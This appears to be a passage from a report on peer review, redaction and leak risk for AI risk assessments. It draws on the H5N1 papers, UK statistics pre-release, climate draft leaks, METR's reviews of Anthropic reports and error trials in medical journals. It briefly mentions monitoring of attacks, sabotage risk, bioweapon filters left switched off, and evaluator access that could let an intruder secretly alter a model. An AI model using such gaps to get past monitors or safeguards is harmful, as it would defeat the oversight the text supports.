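Biologists faced a similar dispute in 2011 over the detail in two papers on the H5N1 bird-flu virus. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had each found that laboratory versions of the virus could spread between ferrets, and they submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of independent experts that advises the government on research that criminals could misuse, read both papers before publication. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded the research (Collins, 2012, *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*).

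In December 2011, the board advised the researchers to publish without key details. It feared that someone could use the data to create and release a highly dangerous virus, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*. The researchers then provided more data and revised their papers, and the board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012.

The board reversed its advice. CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012) reported that the board voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's. The board also asked Fouchier for further revisions.

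CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* gives the board's reasons. The board thought the revised papers did not contain information that would immediately enable someone to threaten public health. The board also cited new evidence, which it did not describe, suggesting that knowing specific mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. It argued that countries can prepare for a pandemic together only if they share information freely. Both papers were published later that year.

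The first advice may still have been right, because the board had different texts and more evidence when it reversed its decision. The reversal does show that the same detail can be useful both to criminals and to the people who protect the public from them. The method the imagined model used to break into networks is another such detail, since the owners of similar networks need to know which weakness to repair.

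The board worried mainly that the authors might reveal too much, whereas METR asked mainly whether Anthropic had removed too much. An AI report on biological weapons needs both checks, probably by different people. METR's staff can judge whether a redacted passage supports a conclusion, but an infectious disease specialist is better placed to judge whether the passage is safe to publish.

The board also let the public see that it was divided. Six of the eighteen members who voted on Fouchier's paper disagreed with the majority after reading the same text. METR's statements, by contrast, give one verdict for the whole organisation. If a third of its reviewers thought a deletion was important, readers would want to know, and METR could tell them without revealing the deleted passage.

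### Candour and evidence

Supporters of redaction argue that companies write and share more when they know they can keep some of it private. METR's work gives this argument some support, since the companies in the Frontier Risk Report and the Hugging Face investigation would almost certainly have shared less confidential material if they had expected all of it to be published. Nobody can say how much less, because no developer has published both a report written for confidential readers and one written for the public from the start.

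Critics can reply that redaction removes the evidence outsiders need to find mistakes. In the 2025 review, for example, METR considered the estimates of effective compute material to its assessment but had to trust Anthropic's figures, and the public had to trust METR. If Anthropic had published even a rough range, other researchers could have compared it with their own estimates.

The strength of each argument depends on the reason for the deletion. The case for redaction is strongest when the text would help someone cause harm, because publication can't be undone and a few vetted specialists can still examine the evidence. Text deleted for security should normally be restored once the company has fixed the weakness. The case for protecting trade secrets is weaker, since redaction mainly benefits the company while readers lose the information. A company can often replace a trade secret with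 a range, a comparison or a short description, as Anthropic did after METR's request, and it could commit to publishing the original after two years.

Someone checking the redactions can also compare them with what the company publishes when its results are favorable. If a developer advertises the share of attacks its monitoring caught one month, it has little basis for claiming that the next month's lower figure is a trade secret.

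## How review causes and prevents leaks

Redaction removes sensitive passages from the published version of a risk assessment, but not from the full draft. Colleagues, company staff, officials and outside experts may read that draft before publication, and any of them could leak it. There is more evidence about this risk from official statistics and climate science than from AI, because people in those fields have shared drafts widely for decades.

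### Disclosure, exposure and theft

A reader may disclose a draft deliberately, for instance by sending it to a journalist. Someone may expose it by accident, by mistyping an address or storing the file where anyone can open it. An outsider may also steal it from someone with legitimate access. In the imagined assessment of forty simulated networks, an angry researcher might give a reporter the conclusion that the developer wants to soften, while a thief with the academic reviewer's password would probably want the description of the break-in method. The theft would be less embarrassing than the newspaper story but could do more damage, and the assessor might never learn of it.

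Deliberate leaks, accidental disclosures and theft call for different precautions. The threat of losing access may deter a reviewer from talking to the press, but it won't prevent a misaddressed email. Encryption keeps out many thieves but can't stop an authorised reader from photographing the screen.

Review can also prevent a leak by catching secrets that authors didn't realise they had included. Suppose the assessor copied a simulated network from a real hospital's, and an appendix includes a password that the hospital still uses. A security specialist who spots the password can have it removed before the report is published. Each additional reviewer is less likely to find such a detail, but could leak the draft as easily as the first.

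### What each extra reader adds

If each of n readers leaks independently with probability p, the chance that nobody leaks is (1 - p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 - (1 - p)^n. For illustration, if p were 0.5 per cent, the chance of a leak would be about 10 per cent with 20 readers and about 63 per cent with 200.

Anthropic gives the unredacted version of its risk reports to at least 200 employees. On these assumptions, adding five outside reviewers would raise the chance of a leak from about 63 to 64 per cent. A company that already circulates a draft so widely can't easily justify refusing outside review for fear of leaks, unless it thinks outsiders are much more likely to leak than its own staff.

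Some readers may be more likely to leak than others. If 20 readers each have a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking a draft, the chance of at least one leak is 10 per cent. If one of them instead has a 20 per cent chance, the group's chance rises to 27 per cent. Who the readers are can therefore matter more than how many there are. The risk also grows with the number of drafts. An assessor that shows four drafts a year to 20 people each has a 33 per cent chance of at least one leak during the year, if each reader has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking each draft.

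The assumption of independence is unrealistic, because readers share motives. Suppose half of all drafts are dull and nobody would leak them, while each reader has a 1 per cent chance of leaking a controversial draft. The average chance per reader is still 0.5 per cent, but with 200 readers a controversial draft leaks 87 per cent of the time. The overall rate falls to 43 per cent, and all the leaks are of controversial drafts.

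Readers also share computer systems. If all 200 read the draft through one website, and the only danger is a 0.5 per cent chance that the site's security fails, adding readers does not raise the chance of a leak. But a single failure could expose every draft on the site.

### Early access to British statistics

Until July 2017, British ministers, advisers and press officers could see many economic figures 24 hours before the public. An unexpected inflation figure moves the value of the pound, so anyone who learned it early could make money by trading. Such trading can be detected because the pound starts to move in the right direction before the figure is published.

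Journalists were the first to notice a possible leak of the UK's retail sales figures. In a Reuters analysis carried by Business Recorder, the pound moved in the minutes before the figures were released, in the direction they then justified, in eight of 12 months. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) was showing the figures to 41 people a day early. Eight months out of 12 is weak evidence, because a coin tossed 12 times has about a one in five chance of landing heads at least eight times. Reuters also warned that the pattern might not be statistically significant.

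Alexander Kurov, a finance professor at West Virginia University, examined 207 releases for the Wall Street Journal and found that British government bond futures had moved in the right direction before 59.5 per cent of them. He put the probability that these movements were random at less than 1 per cent, according to WVU Today's *Study by WVU professor for Wall Street Journal points to possible leaks* (2017). More than 100 people had early access to the labour market figures.

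In *Drift Begone! Release Policies and Preannouncement Informed Trading*, Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe (2022) compared pound-dollar futures prices around ten kinds of economic announcement before and after early access ended, using data from January 2012 to December 2019. For each release, they calculated the surprise, which is the published figure minus the median forecast, divided by the standard deviation of such differences. They measured how strongly the surprise predicted price changes in each five-minute interval from 90 minutes before the release to five minutes after.

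Before July 2017, four official announcements moved the market, and three of them (retail sales, consumer prices and industrial production) moved it before they were released. On average, 42 per cent of the total price movement came before release, most clearly in the last half hour. A typical surprise in retail sales moved the pound by about 0.22 per cent, including about 0.10 per cent before the figure was public.

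After July 2017, the movement before release shrank by about 94 per cent. The reaction at release grew by 32 per cent, as one would expect if traders were only learning the news then.

Some traders may have moved early because they were good at forecasting, but that would not explain the change in July 2017. Traders who could, for example, estimate shop sales from satellite pictures or extract economic signals from newspapers would not have lost that skill then. In an earlier study of American announcements, Kurov et al. (2016) thought the early movements probably came from both leaks and better forecasting. Two private business surveys, which no official saw in advance, also moved the pound, but only after their release.

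Kurov and colleagues also checked other explanations. The 2016 Brexit referendum had not changed the pattern significantly. The market had not become more sensitive to economic news in general either, since its reaction to American announcements fell by about 60 per cent after July 2017. Kurov and colleagues can't identify a leaker from their data, and they call their results suggestive of leaks, not conclusive. Their estimates for the later period are less precise because they had only 30 months of data from it.

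One finding fits poorly with the idea that more early readers mean more leaks. The number of people with early access to the figures for gross domestic product rose from about ten in 2009 to around 50 in 2015, yet market prices did not move significantly before the figures were released. Perhaps those 50 people kept the figures confidential, or perhaps none of them had found a buyer for the information.

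### Sweden, Germany and the end of early access

In Sweden, nobody outside the statistics office sees economic figures before publication, not even the prime minister. In data that WVU Today published for January 2011 to March 2017, the pound had moved by an average of 0.065 per cent by the time British figures came out and 0.139 per cent five minutes later, so almost half of the movement came before release. The Swedish krona had moved by an average of 0.003 per cent at release and 0.170 per cent five minutes later. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the British average leaves out gross domestic product, which showed little early movement, while the Swedish average includes it.

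Germany's statistics agency emailed its figures to nine news agencies about half an hour before the official release time and told them not to publish until then. WVU Today's *Analysis by WVU finance professor for the Wall Street Journal prompts Germany* (2018) reports that several of the news agencies received the emails at general addresses that many employees could open. The statistics agency therefore did not know how many people received the figures. Kurov, the WVU finance professor, found suspicious movements in the euro, and the agency ended the practice in December 2017.

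Britain's chief statistician, John Pullinger, gave a different reason for ending early access, writing in *Ending pre-release access to official statistics produced by ONS* (2017) that the damage to public trust outweighed the benefits. He had already cut the number of early readers and the time they had, but concluded that this was not enough. A statistics office loses credibility if people even suspect that insiders profit from its work, so he didn't need to prove a leak.

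On 18 July 2017, the pound fell by about half a cent in the minutes before the inflation figures were published and by almost as much again afterwards, according to Reuters (2017). Some traders suspected another leak, while others pointed out that the pound had just reached a ten-month high and was due to fall. One episode can't settle the question, so the later study of many releases is more useful.

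Under the new rule, a few HM Treasury staff would still see the public finance statistics at every stage because they compiled and checked them, while ministers would have to wait (HM Treasury, 2017). Other officials can get early access in exceptional cases, and the ONS publishes its correspondence about these cases. AI assessors could also distinguish between people who check the work and people who only want to prepare a response. An expert who checks the tests needs the draft, but a minister or journalist can often manage with a short summary on the day of publication.

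In a separate incident, someone at the Department for Work and Pensions who was not approved to see unpublished labour figures shared them with up to 300 people on a social network, according to City AM's *UK Statistics Authority blasts market-moving data leak*.

Early readers probably have less incentive to leak AI assessments than the British figures, which came out every month and which traders could profit from within minutes. But a draft that called a listed company's newest model unsafe could move the company's share price, so assessors should expect that traders might want it, as well as journalists and rivals.

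### Leaked climate drafts

Most people who leaked climate assessments said they distrusted the process or wanted the public to see the text. None of the three best-known cases seems to have involved money.

In December 2012, the American blogger Alec Rawls posted the full second draft of the IPCC's next report on the physical science of climate change. He had access to the draft as a registered expert reviewer and had agreed not to distribute it. He argued that taxpayers had paid for the report and that one sentence, about a mechanism that might amplify the sun's influence on the climate, undermined the case against greenhouse gases. Scientists replied that, according to the same chapter, the effect of cosmic rays on clouds was too weak to matter. The final chapter said only that researchers had proposed various mechanisms of this kind. The main conclusion, that people had caused most of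 the recent warming, stayed the same.

In August 2017, the *New York Times* published a draft of the Climate Science Special Report, which 13 US federal agencies were reviewing. Scientists involved in the work feared that the Trump administration would change or suppress it. An earlier draft had been online since January, after a public comment period, and the newspaper corrected its article. The government published the final report that November with its central conclusion intact. The publicity may have made interference harder, so this outcome doesn't show that the fear was unfounded.

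Two IPCC drafts leaked in 2021. In June, the news agency AFP reported on a draft about the effects of climate change, which warned that life on Earth could recover from drastic climate change by evolving, but that humans could not. The summary that governments approved the following February did not contain that sentence. In August, activists from Scientist Rebellion helped publish a draft summary on ways to reduce emissions. They said they expected governments to weaken it during line-by-line approval. The approved version kept the prominent finding that emissions had to peak before 2025 to limit warming to 1.5°C, but some of those involved complained that governments had removed a reference to vested interests.

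More than 1,000 experts reviewed the drafts of the IPCC report that Rawls leaked. Even if each reviewer has only a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking, the model gives a probability of more than 99 per cent that at least one will. The IPCC can accept this risk because its drafts rest on published research and contain few secrets. A leak may confuse the public about what the panel has concluded, but it doesn't help anyone commit a crime. An AI assessor could show hundreds of people a similar draft, but not a draft that explains how to break into a network.

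The leaks of 2017 and August 2021 also suggest that reviewers would be less inclined to leak if the assessor set a publication date in advance and promised to release the drafts and comments afterwards. A reviewer who fears that someone will weaken the report would then know that the public could eventually see the change, though perhaps too late to affect a decision.

### The exposure of Claude Mythos

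In March 2026, security researchers Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge found a collection of unpublished Anthropic files that anyone could search. It held nearly 3,000 items, including a draft blog post about an unreleased model called Claude Mythos. Pauwels assessed the material for Fortune (2026), whose journalists told Anthropic about it on 26 March. The company then closed public access and blamed "human error" in setting up the system that manages its website.

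Techzine's *Details leak on Anthropic's "step-change" Mythos model* traces the mistake to a system that gave every uploaded file a public web address unless a staff member changed the setting. The leaked files also revealed a private retreat for European chief executives, which Nolan (2026) described along with other internal matters in a companion report for Fortune.

The draft post was an announcement, not a full risk assessment, but it described Mythos as far ahead of other models in cyber capabilities and warned that similar models could find and exploit weaknesses faster than defenders could respond. Readers got these claims without the evidence a system card normally provides.

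None of these accounts connects the exposure to a reviewer. The files were on Anthropic's own publishing system, so they could have been exposed even if no outsider had read a draft. Using fewer reviewers would not have helped, but keeping files private by default probably would have.

Britain's budget watchdog, the Office for Budget Responsibility, made a similar mistake on 26 November 2025, when it published much of the government's Budget before the finance minister had announced it. Three weeks later, Nikhil Rathi, chief executive of the financial regulator, told MPs that he was not looking at any allegations that people had traded on the information, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA chief*. Rathi notes in a letter that the watchdog investigated its error and published the outcome. An AI assessor should do the same after a leak, so that others can check whether their own systems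 have the same fault.

### The security ratings of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on a five-level scale developed by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. A company at level 3 can probably keep out ordinary criminals but not the most capable government hackers. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah.

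The scale measures how well a company protects its model weights, the numbers that determine what a model can do. newmoney's Greek summary of the report, *Financial Times*, stresses that the ratings judge resilience and do not mean that anyone has stolen a model. The ratings don't cover the security of draft assessments. A thief who could reach the weights might also reach the drafts, which companies may well guard less closely, but the coverage describes no such theft.

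It isn't clear how the two sources knew the ratings. They may have deliberately disclosed a confidential assessment, but nothing in the coverage suggests that they had read it as reviewers before publication. Anthropic had itself published a similar admission in its August risk report, acknowledging that its defences were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders and government-backed hackers, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) notes.

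The debate over the report shows a conflict between security and review. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said they would need to restrict employees' access to sensitive information. On the same day, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems. A company can do both, but only if it carefully decides which systems and files an evaluator needs.

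### Protecting a draft

The simplest precaution is to have fewer readers, but those who remain may lack some of the necessary expertise and can't ask a colleague about a doubtful calculation. An assessor can also divide the material, as METR did when it gave each company in the Frontier Risk Report a private report on itself alone. If the assessor divides a report by chapter, though, a reviewer who sees only the chapter on cybersecurity can't notice that it contradicts the one on safeguards.

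A shorter reading period gives people less time to pass a draft on. But most of the suspicious trading in the pound happened in the last half hour before release, so cutting officials' access from a day to an hour might not have stopped it. A reviewer of an AI risk assessment may also need days to examine the test records.

On-site reading keeps the file in a room or on equipment that the author controls. British journalists used to read economic figures about 40 minutes before publication in a locked room without internet or phones. The pound used to move before the figures were published, but this almost stopped after officials lost their early access. The locked rooms were still in use then, which suggests that they were not the main source of leaks.

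Such rooms can fail too. At the US Department of Labor, one journalist used a phone during a session, and news organisations installed computer equipment that staff couldn't verify. The department abolished the sessions in 2020. The ONS stopped holding them when the pandemic began and moved its releases to 7 a.m. In *Alternative Release Time for Economic Statistics*, Keoghan says the change ended speculation on social media before releases, including "false allegations of data leaks". He was defending his own office's decision, but people have less reason to allege a leak when a release has no early readers.

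Confining review to a locked room hinders a technical reviewer more than a journalist, because the reviewer may need her own software to rerun a calculation, several days to think and a colleague to consult. If the room belongs to the assessed company, its staff may also learn which files she opens and which questions interest her. METR and Redwood's investigators worked at OpenAI's premises but still depended on the company for their data, so they did not control the evidence.

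Marked copies help trace a leak. The author can vary a few harmless words, so that one reviewer's draft has "large" where another's has "big". Eight places with two possible words each produce 256 different copies, enough for 200 reviewers. The variations must not change the meaning, or reviewers will be commenting on different claims. A careful leaker can defeat this method by paraphrasing the text or comparing two copies. Putting the reviewer's name across each page is easier to manage, but the name is also easier to remove. Reviewers may worry that they will be blamed if someone steals their copy.

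An embargo is only a promise, and an AI assessor can't punish a company for breaking it as easily as the NTSB punished Boeing. An embargo also stops reviewers from warning others. If a reviewer learns that criminals are already using the method described in the draft, the agreement should let her alert the owners of vulnerable networks at once.

A stolen account can cause a leak even when every reader is trustworthy. In 2026, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research organisation, published a study of outside evaluators' access to AI models, drawing on three workshops with 39 experts. Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* summarises its findings. Companies have no common way to grant, monitor or withdraw access, so evaluators may keep it long after they need it. Thieves could steal their login details, and even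 limited access can help an attacker learn a system's layout. RUSI considered permission to change a model's internals particularly dangerous, because an intruder could alter the model's behaviour without anyone noticing.

RUSI studied access to models, but reviewers' accounts for drafts and evidence have the same weakness. Suppose a thief has a 0.5 per cent chance of getting into an account each month. If the company closes the account after one month, the total risk stays at 0.5 per cent, but if everyone forgets about it for two years, the risk grows to about 11 per cent. An automatic expiry date barely inconveniences the reviewer, as long as she can regain access to review a corrected version. The reviewer's organisation should also delete its copies, although it may need to keep some notes to defend its conclusions later.

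Some of these measures also deter disclosures that would serve the public. The marks in a copy that identify a reviewer who sells a trade secret also identify one who tells a journalist that a company is hiding a serious danger. Reviewers therefore need a lawful way to report such a danger to a regulator without the company's permission. This right should be in the contract before they receive the draft, because a reviewer who has already found a danger will have little power to negotiate.

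## Which errors review catches and which it misses

The main reason to show a draft to more people, despite the risk of leaks, is that they may find mistakes. How many they find depends on the kind of mistake.

The imagined assessor made a slip when it counted one network twice. A slip is a false statement of fact that anyone with the test records could find and correct. A fault in analysis is a bad step from evidence to result. For example, the assessor might give the model ten attempts at each network and compare its results with those of human hackers who had one attempt each. The comparison would be unfair even if every number were right. A conclusion can also be stronger than the evidence for it. Even flawless tests on forty simulated networks would not show that the model will cause a wave of attacks on real ones.

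### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. A model that could do scientists' work without them might speed up AI progress or weapons research beyond anyone's control. Most of Anthropic's tests of this ability had become too easy for its models, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees that it had also used in its sabotage report. METR published its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* in May, when the report had been public for months and customers were using the model. The review describes small mistakes, faulty analysis and a conclusion that the evidence did not support.

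Anthropic had written that none of the 16 participants believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, although the model's system card showed that five of them had at first given more worrying answers. Anthropic told METR privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question, even after a follow-up. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" but had counted the missing answer as a no. METR suggested saying that 15 participants had put the chance below 50 per cent and one had not answered. Readers of the public report could not have found this error because Anthropic had not published the replies.

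The survey's most reassuring answer also covered too wide a range, a fault that careful counting could not fix. That answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so an employee who put the chance at 45 per cent would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 0.1 per cent. The survey would have looked just as reassuring if all 16 employees had put the chance at 40 per cent. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1 per cent or letting people enter their own figure.

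The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Employees read in the introduction that Anthropic would use the survey to help decide whether the model belonged in a more dangerous category, and one heading was about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can judge AI's effect on their own work. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, but they had actually worked 19 per cent more slowly.

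METR found gaps in the wider argument as well. Anthropic had asked whether AI could fully automate research, but progress could speed up dramatically before it could, for example if AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction. Anthropic also assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted Anthropic to argue for it.

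METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own measurements of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field. As in the sabotage review, some of this evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model.

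A reviewer should say separately whether a conclusion is true and whether the report supports it. If METR tells a company only that it agrees with the conclusion, the company has little reason to improve its survey before the next model, and the outside evidence about that model may be less reassuring.

### Why the review has two versions

METR began its official review on 6 March. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. On 27 April, it sent two versions of the review. The original covers the risk report as it stood that day, and the updated version accounts for changes METR expected Anthropic to make in response. METR had also issued two versions of its sabotage report review in March.

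When METR updated its May review, it changed only two points, dropping its objection to the miscounted answer, which it had rated significant, and a minor objection that Anthropic had left out the word "modest" when describing the software improvements mentioned in the survey. Four significant and three minor objections remained, all about analysis. Anthropic could correct the two errors by editing a sentence or two, but it would have needed a new survey or other evidence to answer most of the remaining objections.

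METR recommends reading the original version. In the summary of the updated version, METR says it had no issues with how Anthropic presented the available evidence, and a footnote explains that this assumes Anthropic will correct the count. METR promised another update if the revised risk report differed from what it expected in ways that affected its opinions.

METR's review also did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model, and METR did not read the risk report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms. The gap existed when Anthropic published the February report and during much of METR's review,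 and Anthropic disclosed it in a later risk report. Even a reviewer who read the section on biological weapons might have missed the gap without checking the filters themselves, since a description of a safeguard doesn't show whether it is switched on everywhere.

### Errors in the evidence

An assessment can also repeat errors from the research it cites. In 2026, METR and the research organisation Epoch AI corrected two widely used measures of AI progress.

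METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. METR gives each model a set of about 230 tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve's equation is

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50 per cent.

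METR meant to choose the time horizon h and slope β that best explained each model's results. But its software also subtracted a penalty equal to the square of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. The most capable models succeed at most of the tasks, so few tasks are long enough to show where their curves should reach 50 per cent. For these models, the shallower curve reached 50 per cent at a longer task length, which made the time horizon too long. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that removing the penalty cut recent estimates by up to 20 per cent. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14 and a half hours to 11 hours 59 minutes.

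METR corrected this mistake on 3 March but doesn't say who noticed it or how. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its usual checks, in which several people examine attempts that may have involved cheating and rescore them if necessary. Those checks could easily miss a penalty in the software, because the penalty changes the curve without making any single attempt look strange. METR publishes its code and data, so an outsider could have found the mistake.

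After the correction, METR's Alexander Barry looked for other weaknesses. As a test, he changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This lowered its estimated time horizon from 12 hours to 9, because a few failures at easy tasks had been making the curve shallower. When he left out publicly available tasks, the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. He also thought that errors in the measured human times might be greatly inflating the estimate.

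These analytical choices are debatable, and most of the alternatives gave results within METR's very wide margins of error. A reviewer who checked only the arithmetic would have accepted all of the choices. METR's measurements were also part of its reason for agreeing with Anthropic about Opus 4.6. The mistake had made the model look more capable, so correcting it, if anything, supported METR's opinion.

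Errors in Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a test of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, lowered models' scores, because a model that solves a problem gets no credit if the official answer is wrong. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice on 11 May that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of these flags were right, but people still had to check them. Epoch released the corrected test after human review, according to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a paper that lists it.

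That review found more errors than the notice had suggested. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42 per cent in total, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all the models' scores rose, though their ranking stayed similar. A risk assessment that used the old scores would therefore have understated the models' capabilities, which is more dangerous than overstating them.

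Expert mathematicians wrote and checked Epoch's original problems. Epoch keeps all but 12 of the current problems private because developers could otherwise train their models on the answers. But this also prevents outside mathematicians who might notice a wrong answer from seeing the problems. Similarly, an assessor that limits who can read a draft to prevent leaks also excludes people who might notice errors.

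### Planting errors to test reviewers

Corrections show that reviewers missed errors, but not what share they usually miss, because nobody knows how many errors remain undetected. Medical journals have measured this share by planting errors in papers and counting how many of them the reviewers found.

The *BMJ*, a British medical journal, ran the largest of these trials. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, the journal invited 607 reviewers to take part and used three published papers with the authors' names removed. The researchers had deliberately added nine major errors to each paper. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper, and that the average number of major errors they found ranged from 2.58 to 3.0. Reviewers therefore found about 30 per cent of the major errors on average.

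In two trials from 1998, reviewers missed most of the flaws that researchers had deliberately put in a paper. Fiona Godlee and colleagues planted eight weaknesses in a paper for the *BMJ*, and 221 reviewers found two on average. William Baxt and colleagues sent an invented paper with ten major errors to reviewers for an American emergency medicine journal. About 200 people reviewed it and missed two-thirds of those errors. Sixty-eight per cent did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions, although they needed no private data to see this.

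Reviewers also have trouble noticing what a paper leaves out. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* found that reviewers of medical trial reports missed more omissions than they detected. They requested few changes, but the papers' authors thought most of these helped, for instance by making a conclusion more cautious.

*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four trials of training, with 616 reviewers, and found no effect on the quality of their reports, although the results varied too much to rule one out. In the one trial that measured time, reviewers spent a little under two hours on a paper, with or without training.

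A checklist may help more. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, 119 researchers who had never reviewed a medical trial each used an online tool showing what to look for. They correctly judged an average of 6.39 of nine aspects of a paper's reporting, compared with 5.03 in the journals' usual review. One aspect was whether the authors had changed the main outcome they were measuring, a change that makes it easier to report a success.

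METR's reviewers had weeks rather than two hours and could question the company, so they may have found more than 30 per cent of errors. Nobody has published a similar trial for AI risk assessments. An assessor could run one by planting errors in an old report and giving it to its usual reviewers. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* set a precedent in medical training by putting ten deliberate errors in each of five papers.

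### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972, the US Atomic Energy Commission began a study of how likely nuclear power stations were to have a serious accident. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led it. His team traced how broken pumps, stuck valves and human mistakes could combine to melt a reactor's core, then multiplied the probabilities of the separate failures.

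The commission released a draft for comment in 1974. Physicists convened by the American Physical Society found that the draft seriously underestimated later deaths from cancer, and the team raised its figures. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over the regulation of reactors, published the final report in October 1975.

Reviewers were less successful with the executive summary, the part that most politicians and journalists would read. It claimed that an accident at one of 100 reactors was about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteorite was. The comparison counted people who would die soon after an accident but not those who would die of cancer years later. It also gave readers little idea of how uncertain the estimate was.

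After pressure from Congress, the regulator asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to examine the study. In 1978, Lewis's group praised the method of tracing failures but said it could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. The group thought the study greatly understated its margins of error. It also called the executive summary a poor description of the report and said the final version did not properly address some valid criticisms of the draft.

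In January 1979, the regulator withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable. It also accepted that the original peer review had been inadequate. By then, people had been quoting the summary for more than three years.

Two months later, a stuck valve and operator errors led to the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The full report had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, so its analysis was useful even though its summary was misleading. Reviewers of AI risk reports should compare each sentence of the summary with the chapter behind it to check that it is equally cautious.

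### The glaciers that would vanish by 2035

The Asia chapter of the IPCC's 2007 report on the effects of climate change said that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if the world kept warming at the current rate. Glaciers hundreds of metres thick cannot melt that quickly. The date came from a report by the environmental group WWF, which relied on a 1999 magazine article. A 1996 study with a similar figure for glacier shrinkage gave the year as 2350, so someone may have miscopied the date.

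One reviewer pointed out that the draft said the glaciers would disappear by 2035 but also that they would shrink to 100,000 square kilometres by then, and both could not be true. The Japanese government asked how certain the claim of disappearance was, and another expert mentioned research on glaciers that were growing, but the authors left the date in. Georg Kaser, a glaciologist who had worked on a separate volume on physical science, later said he had warned colleagues in 2006 that the claim was wrong.

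In January 2010, the IPCC admitted that the estimate was poorly substantiated and that the authors had not properly applied its standards of evidence. The UN and the IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. The council's August 2010 report recommended a stronger role for the panel's review editors and more care with sources that are not peer-reviewed.

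In 2011, the IPCC adopted a procedure for correcting published reports. Anyone can report a possible mistake to the panel's secretariat, which passes it to the scientists in charge of the relevant volume. They decide whether it is an error the authors could have avoided with the information available then. New research and differences of opinion don't count as errors, because people could otherwise use corrections to reopen any argument in the report. If the scientists confirm an error after consulting the authors, the IPCC publishes a correction.

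METR dated its time-horizon correction in a public log, and Epoch AI lists its changes and keeps the old version available. But these corrections don't change risk reports that already quoted the old figures. Assessors should state which version of a measure they used, so that readers can tell whether a later correction affects the assessment.

### How many reviewers to ask

If each reviewer has a 30 per cent chance of finding a particular error, as in the *BMJ* trial, and reviewers work independently, the chance that all n miss it is 0.7^n. In the earlier leak model, each reader had a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking the draft.

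| Reviewers | Chance that all miss the error | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 34% | 1.5% |
| 6 | 12% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 3% | 4.9% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

Increasing the number of reviewers from three to ten lowers the chance of missing the error by about 31 percentage points and raises the chance of a leak by about three. Increasing it from ten to twenty lowers the chance of missing the error by less than three points but raises the chance of a leak by almost five.

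The best number of reviewers depends on how much harm a leak would do compared with the missed error. If the harms were equal, adding reviewers would be worthwhile up to the twelfth. If a leak were ten times as harmful, an assessor should stop at six. If it were a hundred times as harmful, catching this error alone would not justify even one reviewer. An assessor can therefore show the chapter on statistical methods to many people, but the instructions for breaking into a network to very few.

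A draft usually contains more than one error, which strengthens the case for more reviewers. If it has ten that are equally hard to find, three reviewers will miss three or four of them on average. Ten reviewers will find all ten errors about three-quarters of the time.

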